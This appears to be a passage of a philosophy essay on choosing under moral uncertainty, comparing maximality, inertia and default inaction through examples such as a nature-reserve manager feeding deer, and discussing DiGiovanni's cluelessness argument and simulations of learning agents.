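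One way of filling that gap assigns a value of a trillion to curing the headache and 1 to saving the hundred lives. Curing the headache then has an expected value of about 100 million, compared with about 1 million for saving the lives. Other ways of filling the gap favour saving the lives, so the two options are incomparable even though the agent is almost certain which is better. Most important choices help some people at the expense of others, so even the slightest credence in this theory would make the options in nearly all of them incomparable. But this doesn't justify doing nothing here, because doing nothing is worse than either way of helping on both theories.

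MacAskill and his co-authors reply that we shouldn't assume a common unit between utilitarianism and a theory that rejects most comparisons. They instead rescale the theories to have equal variance. If the missing comparisons are filled in the way least favourable to saving the lives, the headache has a value of 1 and the lives a value barely above 0. After rescaling, the headache scores about 2.12 higher than the lives on that theory, and the lives score higher by the same amount on utilitarianism, so the more credible theory determines the choice.

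This works when the agent has little credence in the troublesome theory, but the gap returns if her credence in it exceeds half. Tarsney raised a different objection. Suppose one theory values only pleasure, and another values pleasure and beauty but allows no trade-offs between them. The theories seem to agree about pleasure, so it is odd to deny them a common unit. MacAskill and his co-authors are not convinced that this is odd, but they suggest that the agent could equalise the variances of pleasure and beauty within the second theory. To reach a verdict this way, she would have to add an exchange rate that the theory rejects.

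In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes leaving out the theories that can't rank the options being compared. Someone might be 90% confident in a theory that can't rank kicking a puppy against leaving it alone. On this proposal, she shouldn't kick it if kicking is worse according to her other theories taken together. This seems right for two options, since the theory she leaves out gave her no reason to kick the puppy.

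With three options, the agent may leave out different theories for different pairs. Suppose theory 1, with a credence of 0.6, ranks A above B by 10 and can't compare C with either. Theory 2, with a credence of 0.4, gives B a value of 2, C a value of 1 and A a value of 0. Weighted by credence, A beats B by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. Only theory 2 can compare C with the others, so B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.4, and the three comparisons form a cycle. DiGiovanni would screen out some options, then add up the margins of the rest. If all three survive, A wins with 5.2 − 0.4 = 4.8. If B were unavailable, C would win, so a losing option can affect the result, as it can under the Borda rule.

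### Picking an unbeaten option or staying put

Even the best method of combining theories may leave gaps, so an agent needs a rule for choosing when it does. Under maximality, she may choose any option that no other option beats. One option beats another if its expected value is higher at every credence in her range. Ingrid may therefore feed the deer or leave them alone, but she may not remove the wolves.

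In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed the inertia assumption, which is that people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better. If we treat this as a rule for what Ingrid should do, her choice depends on what she already does.

| What Ingrid does now | Maximality permits | Inertia requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the animals alone | Feeding or leaving alone | Leaving alone |
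| Feeds the deer | Feeding or leaving alone | Feeding |
| Removes wolves | Feeding or leaving alone | Feeding |

Her options, credences and values are the same in every row. Inertia requires doing nothing only if she was already doing nothing. If she has been feeding the deer for years, it requires her to order more hay, just as Nadia might have to order another oil bond. To make inaction the default in every case, the rule would have to favor inaction rather than the status quo.

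*The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay written by Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 and posted by a software engineer named Dan, gives the central objection to doing nothing by default. If an act and inaction are incomparable, inaction is not better, so incomparability gives Ingrid no more reason to leave the deer alone than to feed them.

Defenders of inaction can look for the missing reason in its practical advantages, since leaving the deer alone saves work. Suppose the work makes feeding worse by 1 on both theories. The expected value of feeding then ranges from −3 to 3, so the options are still incomparable. If the work makes feeding worse by 5, leaving the deer alone is better at every credence, so maximality rules out feeding too. The saved work can therefore settle the comparison, but when it doesn't, it gives Ingrid no further reason to do nothing.

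Inaction may also keep options open. Ingrid can start feeding the deer next winter, whereas she may be unable to bring back wolves she has removed. This is a good reason to avoid irreversible acts, but deer that starve this winter can't be brought back either. The comparison between acting and doing nothing should include the value of keeping options open, which can favor either.

A third defence is that a default lets people avoid arbitrary choices. Choosing arbitrarily does seem a poor way to run a nature reserve, and it can leave Ingrid with a worse plan. Suppose she starts with the cheaper hay, then decides to stop feeding, and later resumes with the ordinary hay. Maximality permits each step if she considers it separately, but the final plan is worse by 1 on both theories than staying with the cheaper hay. Under inertia, she would not have taken the first step.

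This is the best argument for inertia, but it supports only sticking to a plan once one has begun, and gives no reason to do nothing before there is a plan. Ingrid could also avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She could then start or stop feeding the deer, but not go back to the more expensive hay.

### Withholding judgement and withholding action

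There does seem to be a default for belief. Suppose two equally reliable informants disagree about whether a claim is true. Tucker argues in *Withhold by Default* that you must then withhold judgement. But if pressing either of two buttons would save a life, you may press whichever you like. Equally strong reasons therefore require you to withhold judgement about a claim, but let you choose freely between actions.

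Tucker explains the difference by a standing reason to withhold judgement, which applies before any evidence comes in. Someone who withholds judgement avoids both believing a falsehood and disbelieving a truth. When the evidence on each side is equally strong, it cancels out, so even a tiny standing reason is enough to favour withholding judgement.

He thinks that action has no such default. For any claim, the choice is always between believing it, disbelieving it and withholding judgement, so the same one can be the default in every case. The options for action vary, and a person may have three or three million, so it is hard to see how one could be the default before anyone looks at the details.

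Nadia's case casts doubt on the reply that doing nothing is nearly always available, because keeping still, carrying on as before and refusing to decide led to different results. Even where inaction is easy to identify, it can still be gravely wrong, so it isn't safe in the way that withholding judgement is, which rules out having a false belief about the claim.

Tucker's argument also applies to ties rather than gaps. He notes that incommensurable reasons are not equally weighty, so they don't cancel out in his sense. A small standing reason for inaction, worth 0.1 to Ingrid, would settle an exact tie, but the expected value of feeding the deer relative to leaving them alone would still range from −2.1 to 3.9. She should probably withhold judgement about which option is better, but she can do that and still feed the deer.

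### DiGiovanni's argument about total consequences

In 2025 and 2026, contributors to an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, debated whether gaps of this kind are everywhere. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that no one is ever justified in preferring one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, which means comparing the consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times.

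His argument has three premises. First, to prefer an act on these grounds, we must have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and any precise estimate or best guess that supplied one would be arbitrary. Third, our understanding of any two acts' consequences is that coarse, partly because there are outcomes we haven't thought of.

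In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from July 2026, DiGiovanni gives an example of how a new consideration can reverse a judgement. Many people who cared about animals thought persuading others to eat less beef was clearly good. They changed their minds when they realised people might eat smaller animals instead, which would mean more animals suffer. He expects there are more such surprises, and he thinks the far future is much harder to understand than people's diets.

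In *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), Jim Buhler objects that no clear line separates an understanding good enough to support a best guess from one that is too coarse. DiGiovanni grants in the session that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences. He includes every probability distribution when choosing just one would seem arbitrary. The third premise therefore depends on judgements about what is arbitrary, and people who feel more confident about the future can reasonably reject it.

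DiGiovanni claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any intervention over any other option, including inaction. *The Trap of Suspended Judgment* (2026) reads this argument as advice to stop acting, and replies that suspending a decision needs a justification too. But DiGiovanni, commenting on *The Learning Trap*, denies that he ever recommended inaction.

He thinks other values, such as compassion or a rule against dishonesty, have to guide action, and these may well require someone to act. He lists saving resources until the situation is clearer as an option for people who think saving requires no arbitrary judgements, but he argues that leaving decisions to the future faces similar problems. His position is consistent, and someone who treats his argument as a reason to do nothing has misapplied it.

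In August 2026 the forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays and that the judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, did not significantly change their minds. But two of the winning essays raise problems for maximality.

Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can reject some unbeaten options if she can randomise. Suppose one option saves 20 people if a certain claim is true, another saves 20 if it is false, and a third saves two for certain. Her credence in the claim could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Neither gamble beats the third option, because each saves only one person in expectation at one end of that range. But a coin toss between the gambles saves ten in expectation at every credence, so it beats saving two for certain.

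Thornley concludes that Ingrid should choose an option that is best at some credence. Clifton considers this very weak support for an option, since the same option may be terrible at other credences, and he would not let it override other plausible moral views. Thornley's conclusion also doesn't rule out leaving the deer alone, which is Ingrid's best option whenever her credence is below 0.5.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that a single outlying probability distribution can turn a clear preference into a gap. He suggested measuring preference by degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Feeding the deer has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 3, and leaving them alone has 0 for both, so feeding is better to degree 1/3.

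This would give Ingrid some guidance, whereas inertia just keeps her where she is. Clifton worries that the edges of the range are too vague to yield even a degree. His worry is reasonable in her case, because if the lowest credence she allowed were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the expected value of feeding would range from −4 to 4, and the preference would vanish.

### What agents learn if they never act

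Doing nothing by default may also preserve the ignorance that led to it. *The Learning Trap* tests this by simulation. In the main model, an agent faces ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. Each intervention has a fixed true value, drawn at random so that about half are harmful. At each of 500 steps, the agent picks one option and, if it is an intervention, gets a noisy measurement of its value. Fable 5 ran the model 300 times with four kinds of agent.

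| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Has exact credences and acts when a value sampled from them is above zero | About 661 |
| Free picker | Has vague credences and picks at random among unbeaten options | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Has the same vague credences and acts only if an intervention's lowest expected value is above zero | 0 |
| Random | Picks any intervention | Near 0 |

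At the start, the expected value of every intervention ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two agents with vague credences. The model's updating rule reduces the width of that range from 3 to 3/(1 + *n*/4) after *n* tries of an intervention, so twelve tries reduce it to 0.75. The free picker starts with eleven unbeaten options, has fewer than two on average by step 100, and has one by the end. The defaulter never tries anything, so its ranges never narrow. The difference between the free picker and the precise agent is too small to matter.

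The defaulter's score follows from the set-up, since −1.5 is below zero and nothing can change it, so running the model 300 times adds no evidence. The free picker's success is more informative, because it shows that vague credences need not do an agent much harm if she is willing to experiment. But its success depends on the generous assumptions that every try yields a measurement that is right on average and covers everything that matters about the intervention, and that a harmful choice does no lasting damage.

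In a second model without feedback, an agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on an arbitrary best guess and tossing a coin both averaged 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero, and abstaining scored exactly zero. Abstaining avoids the risk of a bad result but is no better on average. The essay concedes that this is the situation DiGiovanni describes and that he is right about it.

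The third model compares plans instead of single acts. Staying in a familiar field is worth 1 per step. Entering an unfamiliar one reveals whether it is good or harmful. If it is good, it is worth 2 per step. If it is harmful, the agent loses 50 and one step's work before going back. Compared with staying, exploring therefore gains her *T* over *T* steps or loses her 51, so it is better if her credence *p* that the field is good satisfies *pT* > 51(1 − *p*). With 500 steps, *p* only has to be above about 0.09. An agent whose credence ranges from 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore explore, even though she can't say whether the field is likely to be good.

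DiGiovanni replies that we don't know how long we have. If *T* might be as low as 100, exploring is worse at a credence of 0.15, so it is no longer better at every credence. He adds that learning something new about a field is much easier than learning everything that could reverse one's judgement of it. In the question-and-answer session, he doubts that success at near-term forecasts would carry over to the far future with enough precision. Dan thinks it would carry over to some extent. They disagree largely about how much we can learn from experience, and a simulation can't settle that if it stipulates the feedback.

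Trying an option out has a further limit when the doubt is about morality. If Ingrid feeds the deer for a few winters and counts how many survive, she will learn how well feeding works. That would be a good reason to try it if she were unsure about its effects. But her gap comes from a vague credence in a moral theory, and the number of surviving deer is no evidence about whether people should leave wild animals alone.
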